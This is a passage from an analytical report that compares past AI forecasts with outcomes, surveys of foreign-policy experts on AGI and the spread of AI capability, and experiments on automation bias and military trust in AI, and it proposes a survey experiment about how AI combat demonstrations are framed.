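In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of FRI's panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what had happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He found that leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and suggests that when they predicted something within six months, a reader should have expected it within six to 18 months.

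| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task completed 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
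| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. He gives two main reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a pace midway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also failed to appreciate how quickly low scores can grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, adding two points in each of the next three periods gives 10%, while doubling it each time gives 32%.

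Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his conclusion supports a view he already held, though he also reports his own mistakes. More importantly, his ranking covers a single period in which AI progress sped up. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will do well in such a period, whether they have real insight or a product to sell. Company leaders would probably rank much lower after 18 months of slow progress.

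"Almost everyone" is also too sweeping. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on an earlier survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. That group expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected by the end of 2026. But its median forecasts were about 13 percentage points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

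The biggest surprises came in mathematics. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, as one of the few people who had predicted such progress. When Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy." Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, which in 2021 described breakthroughs in more general AI as decades away. Either he had changed his mind by 2025 or the commission's consensus had never matched his view.

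*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that people who publish dates for AGI generally moved them earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, all but Todd either stopped moving them earlier or moved them later. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. Under Bayes' rule, forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change of mind, because anyone who expects next year's models to persuade them that AGI is closer already has a reason to move their date earlier now.

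The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made an especially large change to its forecasts in November 2026. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had described extremely fast progress, and Todd reports that events have since moved at 70–90% of that pace. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because AI was helping with the research. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they meant AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, the most optimistic of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

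METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, so this is a big change to base on one rough estimate. The estimate also concerns work inside a company, which outsiders can't watch as they could a Go match. People who rely on public demonstrations may therefore learn about such changes later than forecasters do.

### What these forecasts leave out

Benchmark scores and revenue are good tests of claims about the pace of AI progress, because anyone can compare the forecast with the result. They are much weaker tests of whether AI will be useful to a military. A computer can check answers to FrontierMath questions, but it can't check most military plans. Spending shows that customers find AI valuable, but most of them don't face an enemy trying to deceive their software.

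The required reliability also differs. METR's measure allows one failure in five, which may be acceptable when a programmer can run the code and correct it. If a headquarters needed ten such tasks done in a row and nobody corrected the errors, the sequence would succeed only about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

Forecasters underestimated what models could do but were more accurate about the effects on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, had expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. In defense, too, AI capabilities could advance faster than their use, because training, procurement and security rules slow adoption. Planners would need to forecast military use separately from capabilities.

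Cybench is closer to military work than most benchmarks, and forecasters in the Epoch AI survey were further off on it than on FrontierMath. An official who heard in 2025 that forecasters were doing well on mathematics could still have been unprepared for the progress in hacking. But Cybench is a set of hacking exercises and, like AISI's early tests of Mythos, can't show how a model would fare against a well-defended network.

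### Surveys of foreign policy experts

Think tanks have put similar questions to people who work on security and foreign policy. For *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the Atlantic Council surveyed 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners from 72 countries in November and December 2025. The respondents came from the council's own network. About half were American, and roughly three quarters were over 50. According to IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036*, 58% expected AGI by 2036.

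The median AI expert on FRI's panel was much more cautious, giving AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 (an 80% chance of it happening this century, multiplied by a 25% chance of it coming that early if it does). The Atlantic Council's figure is a share of respondents, while FRI's is a typical expert's probability. FRI also set a demanding definition of AGI, whereas the Atlantic Council described it more loosely as AI that "matches or even surpasses human capabilities." Even allowing for these differences, the strategists seem to have expected more from AI than many specialists did. They may turn out to be right, as people who expected fast progress often have been recently.

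In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations about who would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. The survey ran from April 30 to June 16, 2026. In 46% of the 362 responses, experts expected this ability to remain concentrated among two or three actors, and in 54% they expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few chose the middle of the scale. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49.

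Brandt and Segal also asked what would change the experts' estimates. More than 65% said that a major open-source release of a frontier model would spread these capabilities more widely. Asking this is a useful way to study demonstrations because it records the experts' expectations before the event. But a similar release, DeepSeek-R1, had already happened in January 2025, so some experts may have been describing a conclusion they had drawn from it.

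Neither survey reveals much about what armed forces expect. Of the 232 people who answered the Council on Foreign Relations survey's optional questions about themselves, 12% (about 28) worked for a national government, and the published results don't separate soldiers from civilians. The Atlantic Council's respondents also included people in government, but its description of the sample doesn't give the number. Claims about what "the military" expects from AI therefore rest mainly on documents such as PLA Daily articles, procurement records and speeches. People write these with superiors, budgets or the public in mind, whereas an anonymous survey could let officers admit that they are unsure.

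### Experiments on trust and crisis decisions

Experiments can isolate causes in a way that ordinary surveys can't. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give participants different versions of the same scenario, so a large enough difference in the answers must come from the changed wording and not from the participants' backgrounds.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, presented experiments of this kind involving American national security practitioners. The Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making* reports a "significant effect" on their decisions in an international crisis when either friendly or rival forces used AI. Beliefs about AI can therefore affect choices about force even if the AI performs no better than people. In statistics, "significant" means that chance is an unlikely explanation, so a planner can't learn from that word alone whether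 AI makes officials more or less willing to fight, or by how much.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on misplaced trust in AI with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, but the pattern suggests that giving military personnel a short briefing on AI could produce more misplaced trust than giving them none.

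In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly showed an American nuclear attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the system used no machine learning, but argues that an officer with too much faith in an AI warning system might not question it as Petrov did. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's tests of American military cadets are more useful than this single case for learning how common such good judgment is, because many people face the same problem under controlled conditions.

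Horowitz and Kahn also found that trust depended on whether they described the adviser as highly competent. Such a description is similar to news that an AI has beaten a champion. But neither they nor Lin-Greenberg showed participants a demonstration and varied what the participants knew about its rules. That experiment would directly test whether a demonstration's design shapes what strategists believe.

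In such an experiment, every officer would read that an AI agent beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Half would also read that the agent knew the exact position of both aircraft and could ignore two training safety rules. All of them would then estimate the chance that AI will beat expert pilots in real combat within ten years. If the estimates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, the experiment would need roughly 100 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between the groups' averages. One staff college class might provide enough officers.

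If the two groups gave similar answers, the officers might have assumed that the contest was simplified, or might not have understood why perfect information matters. Asking them to explain their estimates would help tell these possibilities apart. The researchers could tell a third group only that the agent's developers had picked the rules. This would test whether officers discount a result when they have a general reason for suspicion but no details. DARPA set the rules in the real trials, so the researchers would have to tell this group afterwards that the description was false.

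Researchers can also ask people what they would conclude from a result before it exists. METR (2025) worked with FRI on a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, who predicted how AI would affect society if models achieved various hypothetical results on tests of AI research. The sample was small, so the survey was mainly a trial of the method. A defense ministry could do the same before a major test by having its analysts write down what they would conclude from a win, a narrow loss and a heavy loss. If an analyst planned to request the same budget in all three cases, the ministry would know that the test could not change the request.
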